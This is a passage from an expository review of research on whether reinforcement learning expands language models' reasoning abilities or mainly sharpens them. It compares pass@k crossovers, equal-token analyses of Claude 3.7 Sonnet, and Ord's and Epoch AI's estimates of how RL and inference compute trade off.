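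On the programming benchmark, ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% in Azizi and colleagues' test and only 32.9% in Karan and Du's, presumably because of differences in prompting or scoring. The original method added 12 points in Azizi and colleagues' test and 29 in Karan and Du's.

Zhang and colleagues tried the original method on harder problems and limited every method to 8,192 tokens. The table shows their results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Greedy decoding means always taking the most likely next token.

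| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| RL | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME, and with an 8-billion-parameter model it did slightly worse than ordinary sampling in both years. It still helped on MATH, where it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL across three models. On AIME, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that searches for likely text may well produce more of it.

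The test may be a little unfair to power sampling. It split 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks of 512, and Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more rewrites, but the test kept the number of rewrites at ten. Even so, nobody in this exchange has shown that sharpening a base model reproduces what RL does on problems that require long reasoning.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and RL models side by side on the same text. They used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Those tokens differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504.

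This is good evidence that the base model can write most of a successful solution, but weak evidence that the training was unnecessary. The RL model had to supply the other 4% of the tokens, and each one changed the text that the base model then continued. The output also doubled in length, so the extra tokens may account for part of the 90.5%.

The researchers then looked for a simpler substitute for the RL model. The RL model's answers normally opened with "Alright", whereas the base model's openings varied widely and often went straight into calculation. Making the base model start with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain from RL. That figure is rough, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, or 17% of the gain, and the base model's own score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. But if one word can recover even a fifth of the gain, RL worked partly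 by steering the model toward a kind of text it could already continue.

The later tokens were harder to replace. When the procedure opened with "Alright" and then used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule reduced it to 4.5%, although the RL model used the word nearly six times per answer. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words. The RL model had evidently learned something about which word to write where that these simple rules didn't capture.

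The mixed procedure also solved 67.5% of the problems in at least one of 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The RL model's choices can therefore raise accuracy without the loss at large k that Yue and colleagues found, at least when the base model generates the rest. The loss seems to accompany RL's changes to the whole distribution of answers, and better training might avoid some of it.

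### When a crossover is real

All of this assumes that the base model really overtakes the RL model. Yang (2026), a statistician and not the s1 author of the same name, tests this assumption in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Estimates of pass@100 and pass@101 use the same samples and their errors tend to be correlated, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead puts a single confidence band around the whole curve of differences, and accepts a crossover only if the RL model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

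Nine public RL models went through this test with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing many models at once. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. The curves for all four visibly crossed, at values of k between 25 and 74, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance. Failing the test does not rule out a crossover. For one of the nine, Yang estimates that the data had only a 21% chance of revealing a true loss, despite 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each.

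The token limit also had a large effect. DeepScaleR is a 1.5-billion-parameter model made by training a model distilled from R1 with RL. Yang compared the two models on the same 1,000 problems under three token limits, counting unfinished answers as wrong.

| Token limit | Starting model's answers that hit the limit | RL model's answers that hit the limit | RL lead at k = 1 | RL lead at the largest k | Crossover |
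|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible, may be chance |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported |

The short limit hid the crossover by penalising the starting model, which left more answers unfinished. It also made RL look more than twice as useful at k = 1. A short limit can also penalise RL models. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, they reached the limit more often than the starting model and scored lower at every k. But truncation does not explain the crossovers in the four models from Yue and colleagues, because very few of those answers reached the limit.

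To get a cleaner result, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. Crossovers occurred, but they were small and depended on the model. The base models overtook two RL models with 1.5 billion parameters somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. DeepScaleR led its base model by 7.6 points with one attempt and trailed it by 2.0 points with 128. For two RL models with 7 billion parameters, the results did not support a loss to the base models at up to 128 attempts, and one of the two stayed ahead throughout.

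### Where the losses come from

Yang found that RL can have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard for the starting model. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the trained model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Each of the two real crossovers had 33 "locked" problems, about 3% of the total, which the starting model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the RL model never did. Across all the pairs with crossings that Yang examined this way, the share was about 2% to 3%. At k = 128, the gap between the models is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of locked ones, divided by the total of 1,060 problems. DeepScaleR's deficit of 2.0 points therefore implies that it solved about 12 problems that its starting model never did.

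Some locked problems probably went unsolved through bad luck. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing in any given 128. But many of the losses are real. In an earlier test of one model, 13 of 22 locked problems stayed unsolved through 4,352 attempts each. The model usually finished its answer and often gave the same wrong one every time. When Yang started the model off with part of a correct solution, the first 128 tokens never helped, and the first 4,096 led to a right answer only 17% of the time.

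*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for how rare solutions disappear. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a GRPO group of eight attempts has no correct answer 92.3% of the time, and such a group contributes nothing to training. Updates from other problems keep changing the same weights, so the model can lose the rare solution before training rewards it. Zhou addresses this by keeping the model close to the base model on problems that the base model fails in all eight tries. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k over ordinary GRPO, which suggests that part of the loss comes from a flaw in the training method.

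Public models differ in their data and training, so Yang also trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under controlled conditions. Four used variants of GRPO for 100 updates. A fifth learned by imitating written solutions to 1,405 problems. Yang tested them on 3,000 new problems, sampling 256 answers to each and then 4,096 answers to the 700 hardest. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), a typical GRPO version led the base model by 23 points and the imitation version led it by 12. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The imitation version never fell behind the base model and was 24 problems ahead at 4,096 attempts.

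Only one of the four GRPO crossovers passed Yang's full test, and at 4,096 attempts the deficits were small enough to be due to chance. A run of 100 updates is also very short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. Still, the contrast with imitation agrees with the distillation result from Yue and colleagues. Examples can give a model solutions that it would not find by itself, whereas ordinary RL can reinforce solutions only after the model finds them.

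### The "No Free Lunch" theorem

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that some loss is unavoidable in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Liu treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of solution methods, with probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose method A solves 70 of 100 problems, method B solves only the other 30, and the base model picks each half the time. RL then shifts the model to picking A 90% of the time and B 10%.

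| Attempts | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% |

By the theorem, if each method solves some problems that no other method can, any change that raises average accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The base model is guaranteed to overtake the RL-trained model at large k only if the hardest problems also depend entirely on methods that do worse than average overall, because RL makes those methods rarer. If a strong method also works on the hard problems, the base model need not overtake. If one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without lowering its success rate on any of them.

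Liu says this could reconcile Yue and colleagues with researchers who find that RL does extend a model's reach, since each side could be right where its conditions hold. That seems fair, but Liu's subtitle implies that every pass@1 gain lowers pass@k, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Liu's model also assumes that RL can neither create a method nor make an existing one work better, and much of the disagreement is about whether it can. Checking one's work helps with many kinds of problem, so it may be closer to the exception than to the rule.

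### Longer and staged training

ProRL (2025) is the usual counterexample to Yue and colleagues. Its developers contend that RL extends what a model can solve if training is long enough and covers varied subjects. The ProRL model was one of the two in Yang's cleaner test that had real crossovers. It led its starting model by 11.4 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.1 at k = 128, which implies about 11 newly solved problems and 33 locked ones. So prolonged RL made some new problems solvable, but on competition mathematics the model lost more problems than it gained. The test provides little evidence about the other subjects in ProRL's training, where the case for new abilities might be stronger.

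Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past the limit in stages. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems that the model could barely solve or could not solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of those problems, then ran GRPO on a range of problems that it could now partly solve. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

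The teacher's solutions make this a mixture of imitation and RL, and Cai and colleagues do not report what imitation alone would have achieved. Some of the baseline scores are also suspiciously low. One starting model, distilled from a later version of R1, solved only 10% of the 2025 AIME in 256 attempts, less than half of what random guessing would score in as many attempts. The model was probably not finishing its answers. If so, training may have helped partly by making them fit the length limit.

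The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct look more reliable. Its pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME. That is a gain of seven problems out of 60, compared with one for ordinary RL.

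## How much of the gain remains at an equal token budget

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it started from at the same number of tokens removes the effect of length. The trained model should keep most of its lead only if that lead comes mainly from the training rather than from the longer chain of thought. Two analyses of the same Anthropic model, published two months apart in 2025, reached different conclusions.

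### One model, two splits

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" off, or on with a chosen token budget, without changing the model's weights. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI used it and several OpenAI models to estimate how big an advance reasoning training had been. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase an ordinary model's pretraining compute to reach the reasoning model's score.

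To express the gain as a multiple of pretraining compute, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark score for a family of ordinary models. They found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, then divided it by the ordinary model's compute. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute, although Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute. For Claude, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

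They also split the Claude gain into two parts. They assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Under that assumption, the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off comes from the training, and the further improvement with thinking on comes from the extra inference compute. The two contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so equal shares of a tenfold gain are factors of about 3.2 each.

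Ho and Berg noted that even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so their "training" step included some extra inference compute. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) used the same data to correct for this. Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against average token count, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through them. The height of the line at 3.5 Sonnet's token count estimates what 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote no more than its predecessor. The distance from 3.5 Sonnet's actual score up to the line is the gain from training at equal tokens, and the rise along the line is the gain from longer chains.

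| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the token counts. On MATH, the line rises 28 points as the chains become about 30 times longer, or nearly 6 points per doubling. Ord puts 3.7 Sonnet's chains with thinking off at about twice the length of 3.5 Sonnet's. With thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet should therefore lead 3.5 Sonnet by about 12 points, 6 from training and 6 from length. Ho and Berg's method attributes all 12 points to training.

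That still makes only about a third of the total, not half, and the units may explain some of the remaining difference. Ord counts percentage points, whereas Ho and Berg convert scores into compute with an S-curve, which is flatter near the top and bottom. On a standard logistic curve, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times as many doublings of compute as going from 50% to 60%. The same scores can therefore give different shares in the two units, and which share grows in the conversion depends on where each gain falls on the curve.

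Both analyses assume the same starting model, so that assumption can't explain why they differ, but it could be wrong for both. Ord argues that any other improvements in 3.7 Sonnet would only strengthen the conclusion, because some of the 4, 6 or 9 points would then not come from RL either. That is right for those points. But better pretraining or data might also have helped the model use long chains, in which case RL contributed less to making the other 15 to 45 points possible.

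Ord's equal-token figure is also an extrapolation. Even at its shortest setting, 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so Ord had to extend 3.7 Sonnet's trend line below its lowest data point. A straight line is especially doubtful on the mock AIME, where scores start near zero, but Ord also tried S-curves there and still found a much smaller gain from training than from longer chains.

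### The same comparison at a long budget

Ord compares the models at 3.5 Sonnet's short token budget. Comparing them at the long budget 3.7 Sonnet uses with thinking on would also hold tokens equal, but it could give a very different result.

On the mock AIME, the total gain is 49 points. If the older model would gain g points from the longer budget alone, the gain from training at that budget is 49 − g. If the extra tokens don't help the older model, g is 0 and all 49 points come from training. If g is 10, 39 points come from training, or about 80% of the total.

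| Older model's gain from the long budget (g) | Training's gain at the short budget | Training's gain at the long budget | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 49 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 39 | 21.5 |
| 45 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average in the last column is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain by averaging over the possible orders. Weighting both orders equally is a choice, and the single number depends on it. The order makes no difference only when g is 45, which would mean that the older model gains as much from a long budget as the trained model does. People who read Ord's 92% as the share of the gain that was available without RL are assuming that the two models gain equally.

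Ord doesn't assume it, and writes that RL taught the model to make productive use of the longer chains. The choice of order fits Ord's question, which is about costs. A company that already has the trained model must still pay for up to 30 times as many tokens per question to get most of the benefit. The comparison at the long budget, which depends on g, is the relevant one for asking whether 3.5 Sonnet could have reached the same scores by thinking longer.

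### Estimating what an untrained model would gain

No public measurement of g exists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results OpenAI published with o1 provide a rough substitute. They include scores for one answer and for a majority vote over 64 answers.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
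| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Generating 64 times as many answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by about 4 points. If g were also 4 for the Claude model on the mock exam, then in the comparison at the long budget, 45 points would be attributed to training and 4 to the longer budget, the reverse of Ord's split.

The substitute has serious weaknesses. It comes from a different model and a different exam, and that exam has only 30 problems, so a 4-point gain is about one more right answer. OpenAI also reports two different starting scores for GPT-4o: 9.3% in its table and 12% in its text. Starting from 12% would shrink the gain to between 1 and 2 points. GPT-4o was also a chatbot that had already gone through post-training, not a base model.

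The larger problem is that sampling 64 separate answers differs from generating one chain 64 times as long. A long chain might have helped GPT-4o more than voting did, or it might have reduced accuracy, in which case g would be negative. Voting also doesn't use all the information in a set of samples. When OpenAI ranked 1,000 of o1's answers with a learned scoring function, o1 scored 93% on AIME, ten points higher than with a vote over 64 answers.

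The table also shows why an equal number of answers does not mean an equal token budget. Going from GPT-4o to o1 with one answer each adds 65 points, and voting then adds 9. If voting comes first, it adds 4 points and the change of model adds 70. The order makes little difference only because o1 uses most of its additional inference compute within a single answer, and this comparison counts that compute as part of the model.

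### When a perfect checker picks the answer

Voting misses some of the right answers that a model produces, so it probably understates g. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft Research study, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assuming a perfect verifier. They tested nine models on eight kinds of task and compared the best of five answers from the weakest ordinary model with the average single answer from the best reasoning model.

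The reasoning model led by only 3.5 points on GPQA and 5.5 on SpatialMap, a test of spatial relationships. The gap was large on AIME, a broader set of Olympiad problems, and two kinds of hard search problem. The small gap on GPQA is weak evidence that the ordinary model is nearly as good, because each question has four options. Five blind guesses include the right one 76% of the time, so a perfect verifier can make an ordinary model look much better than it is.

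The researchers also gave GPT-4o many more attempts at two of the tasks. On the 2025 AIME, its best-of-n accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of calls, up to 256. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, extra calls raised its accuracy on easy cases from 42% to 95%, close to o1's, but brought no significant improvement on hard cases. So even within one type of problem, g with a perfect checker can be nearly the whole gap or nearly nothing.

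*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of RL by comparing base models with their RL-trained versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied one RL recipe to a range of base models. It tested both versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 500 MATH problems under 24 sampling settings, giving each the same number of attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With one, two or four attempts, the base model scored below the RL model under every setting. With eight, it matched or beat the RL model under 2 of the 24 settings, and with sixteen, under 13.

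Here the gain from training shrinks as the budget grows, but on the mock AIME it grows from 4 points to 49 − g, provided g is below 45. Extra attempts with a perfect checker can let the base model catch up, whereas a longer chain of thought mainly helps the trained model.

Sun and colleagues summarise the exchange between the two models with the rule

base attempts needed ≈ α × (RL attempts)^β,

where α depends on the model and task, and β mainly on the type of benchmark. For the MATH problems they set β at 0.6. Suppose α is 3. The base model then needs 3 attempts to match one attempt from the RL model, but only about 16 to match 16, so the RL model's advantage disappears. On GPQA and a test of following instructions, β was about 1, which would keep the advantage at a factor of 3 throughout.

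The distinction between shrinking and constant advantages is useful, but the rule itself is not well established. Its predictions were off by 3.4 points on average, which is not clearly better than the 3.7 points for a much simpler prediction from the base model's greedy decoding. When the researchers extended the budgets beyond 16 attempts, the error on AIME rose to 12.5 points. They also measured budgets in attempts rather than tokens, so if the RL model wrote longer answers, its token budget was larger.

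### A pretrained model with 100 times the compute

One of Ord's later essays estimated that 10,000 times as much RL compute helps about as much as 100 times as much inference compute. xAI's Grok 4 had probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as the version fresh from pretraining. A critic asked whether xAI could therefore have matched Grok 4 by letting the pretrained version think for 100 times as long, or for ten times as long in ten parallel attempts. The critic thought not, because RL raises the level at which a model's inference curve flattens out, and inference compute can replace training only below that level.

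Ord replied that the essay had already said RL makes longer chains useful and that most of RL's benefit comes from this. The point was that users still have to pay for those longer chains, so more RL does not avoid rising costs per question, though people sometimes suggest it does. The critic found this reasonable, and less contrarian than the essay had sounded.

The objection is probably right about the pretrained model. GPT-4o's 4-point gain from 64 votes, when o1 was 65 points ahead, supports it. Ord's exchange rate compares RL with the inference curves of models already trained with RL, so it gives no reason to expect the same return on a pretrained model. But the objection doesn't affect Ord's equal-token figures for Claude, which still count against the claim that RL had made the model much better at the short response length it used before.

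### Longer chains inside the training curve

R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer as its accuracy rose, so its training curve includes some inference scaling. In a 2026 experiment, length and accuracy rose together so regularly that one could have predicted accuracy from length alone.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model on programming-contest problems and tested successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) on 456 hard contest problems. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of average answer length. They describe this relationship as an empirical regularity of their set-up, not a universal law.

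Because every point on a line like this comes from a model with different weights, the line can't show how much of the improvement came from longer outputs. Measuring that would require running an early checkpoint with a late checkpoint's token budget, and the late checkpoint with the early one's. Even that test would be imperfect, because a model that has learned to write 70,000 tokens may not reach an answer if it is cut off early.

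The ByteDance experiment does show, however, that accuracy depends on more than length, because changes to the training altered the relationship between the two. Under the usual fixed limit of 90,000 tokens, a right answer just below the limit received full reward and one just above it received nothing. The researchers replaced this with a random limit between 60,000 and 90,000, so that a right answer of 75,000 tokens was rewarded half the time. Training then slightly favored shorter right answers, while wrong answers scored zero at any length. With this change, accuracy rose more steeply with length.

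The other change was to begin with RL on judging whether a given program was correct. The model practised on about 160,000 candidate programs, and the share of its approved programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%. It then started RL on writing programs. With an average of about 70,000 tokens per answer, it solved about 38% of the test problems, compared with 33% for a model that had skipped the first stage. These 5 points are a gain from training at an equal token budget, although both models had been trained with RL and the better one had more of it. Learning to check had also helped in the multiplication experiment in *e3*.

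Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, controlled length directly. They trained several copies of each of three small models for the same number of steps, but penalised long answers to different degrees. In the method they used most widely, the reward for an answer is

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β × length × max(success rate, 1/G),

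where β sets the strength of the penalty, G is the number of attempts per problem, and the success rate is the share of those attempts that were right. With 16 attempts, each token costs 12 times as much on a problem that the model gets right 12 times as on one that it gets right once. The model therefore learns to be brief mainly on easy problems.

In many of the tests, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best copy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while a copy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The second half of the lengthening that ordinary RL produced there made a single answer less accurate. Doubling the length limit when testing one of the other models didn't remove the decline, so unfinished answers were not the main cause.

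The most common answer, however, kept getting more accurate even when the average single answer did not. An invented example with two problems shows how. At medium length, a model gets the first problem right 90% of the time. On the second, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its single-answer accuracy is 55%, and a vote that picks the most common of many answers gets only the first problem right. With longer chains, the model gets the first problem right 60% of the time and the second 40%, and the most common wrong answer to the second falls to 30%. Single-answer accuracy falls to 50%, but the vote gets both problems right. Longer chains can therefore be a good use of tokens when sampling many answers, even if they are a poor use when sampling only one.

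On the 2025 AIME, the same 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy instead rose from 13.3% to 21.5% as the chains lengthened, with no sign of a peak. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these problems are harder and that even the longest chains they trained were therefore too short to reduce accuracy. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the 5-point decline on the 2024 exam amounts to about one and a half problems.

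## Whether further gains come more cheaply from training or from inference

Most of the points that reasoning models gained over ordinary ones depended on longer chains of thought, but that does not show whether a developer should next add compute to training or to inference. Ord's October 2025 estimate that RL compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute rests on OpenAI's two o1 charts.

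### The slopes of the o1 charts

Both compute axes cover a factor of about 100, so the slopes can be compared. AIME accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% on the inference chart and from about 33% to 66% on the RL chart.

| | Gain from 100 times the compute | Gain per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed to gain 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 60 points | 30 points | 2 |
| RL | 33 points | 16.5 points | 3.6 |

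Taken literally, 3.6 tenfold increases are a factor of about 4,300. Ord describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope, which would imply four tenfold increases, or a factor of 10,000. The accuracies were read off a chart by eye, so they aren't precise enough to show which factor is right.

Ord checked the slope against a chart from the launch video for o3, o1's successor. The chart covers four tenfold increases in RL training, three from o1 and one from o3. Accuracy on a version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88% across them, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the original slope of 16.5.

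If the slope for RL training is half as steep as the slope for inference, ten times as much RL should improve performance about as much as using √10, or roughly three, times as many tokens. This fits OpenAI's charts of performance against tokens, on which o1 uses about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well. o3 uses about three times as many as GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on a set of real software issues. The GPT-5 comparison is a weak check, because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL and infers another tenfold increase from the pattern itself. The o1 comparison holds the number of tokens equal, while on the training charts the chains of thought may have grown along with the RL. If they did, the training charts should show the larger gain, so it is a little surprising that both give the same ratio of RL to tokens.

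Ord then extended the estimate to pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. Citing Jones among others, Ord treats such an increase as equivalent to about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and therefore to about 1,000,000 (1,000 squared) times as much RL compute. This estimate is much less certain than the first, because Jones's exchange rate for Hex gives about 225 instead of 1,000, which lowers the RL figure to about 50,000.

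### A cheap start

Poor returns from RL mattered little at first because developers used so little compute for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Multiplying RL compute by ten from that level would increase the combined total for pretraining and RL by only about a third.

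| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total before (pretraining = 1) | Total after ten times as much RL | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. The last row is roughly where xAI seemed to be in July 2025, when its launch video for Grok 4 included a chart showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord estimated that developers had by then scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 processors that trained Grok 4 with five data centres with 200,000 processors each, and training would use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

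Ord therefore expected another tenfold increase to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The abstract of the preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), adds that most later gains from RL-trained reasoning will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, which will raise the cost of every use.

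### Paying once and paying per question

A developer pays for RL once but pays for tokens with every answer, so the cheaper option depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent. By Ord's rule, the developer can get the same improvement from ten times as much RL or from three times as many tokens. Tripling the tokens adds two cents per question.

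| | RL spending before | RL spending after | Extra one-off cost | Number of questions at which both options cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early on | $1 million | $10 million | $9 million | 450 million |
| Later | $100 million | $1 billion | $900 million | 45 billion |

Early in RL training, more RL is a cheaper way to improve any widely used model than more inference. Later, the same improvement costs less through RL only if the model answers more than 45 billion questions. For someone with a few thousand hard problems, extra inference tokens are cheaper at either stage, provided that they still improve the model's performance.

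The example assumes that RL does not change the length of the answers. If it also doubles their length, each answer costs two cents instead of one. The RL option then saves only one cent per question compared with tripling the tokens, and both break-even points double. This is why Ord argued that users still have to pay for longer chains when models get more RL.

Users may not be willing to pay for more inference. In a discussion of the essay, Ord noted that many people pay around a dollar a day for AI and guessed that about $10 a day would be the limit for most of them. That would cover one tenfold increase in cost per question, after which token use could grow only as fast as token prices fell. A critic replied that models that can do longer and more complex tasks would be worth much more to their users. That argument is more persuasive for companies buying software work than for people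 with a monthly subscription.

### How much the algorithm matters

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a February reply to Ord, accepts much of this, including that buying inference often seems more efficient than buying RL when a model can solve the task with more inference. It objects that Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on a few points from charts without numbers, and that better algorithms can make the RL curve steeper. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the budget, so o1 and o3 may be a poor guide to later models.

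Epoch AI's example of a better algorithm is ScaleRL, which Khatri and colleagues assembled from existing techniques after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They describe a training run with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is accuracy after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

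Suppose accuracy starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1. At a tenth of C_mid, accuracy is 23.6%. The next two tenfold increases raise it to 40% and then 56.4%, adding 16.4 points each. A further tenfold increase adds only 3.2. The first three measurements lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so extending that line would greatly overestimate the fourth.

Khatri and colleagues used their ScaleRL recipe to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted performance in the second half. They also found that the choice of method could change the performance ceiling as well as how quickly the model approached it. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the final layer's outputs at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the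 order in which the model saw the problems, mostly affected speed. Some methods that looked better with a small amount of compute did worse with a large amount.

Epoch AI reads Khatri and colleagues' results as showing that accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with GRPO. If RL's slope on the o1 chart doubled and the inference slope stayed the same, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 100 times as much RL, instead of the 10,000 times that Ord estimated. But Epoch AI notes that these experiments were far smaller than the training of o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues also fitted their curves to accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, although accuracy on the 2024 AIME followed a similar trend.

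ScaleRL does not remove the ceiling on accuracy for a given model and set of problems. Increasing the limit on each answer from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling and led to higher final accuracy. A larger model helped even more, overtaking the final accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. Both changes also increase the compute needed to produce each answer.

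### A shifted line or a flatter one

Ord linked RL's shallow slope to how little a model learns from each attempt. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, while RL with a right-or-wrong reward gives it one result for a whole chain of reasoning. Ord estimated that this kind of RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

A reader of the essay pointed out that this cannot explain the slope. Suppose accuracy under pretraining is a + b·log₁₀(C), and RL is 10,000 times less efficient throughout. Accuracy under RL is then

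a + b·log₁₀(C/10,000) = a − 4b + b·log₁₀(C).

The line is lower, or equivalently further to the right, but each tenfold increase still adds b. The line would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Further gains from training might become harder to obtain for three reasons. Once a model gets 90% of its problems right, the average result provides about half as much information as when it gets 50% right. A model can also learn habits that work on its training problems but not on the test, although more and better problems would reduce that. And if reasoning chains get longer during training, each result takes more compute to obtain.

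Ord accepted the correction and worked out the effect of chain length. DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero seems to show average length growing from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or about one token per step. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if length stayed constant. More generally, if length grows as the number of steps to the power k, the slope is divided by k + 1.

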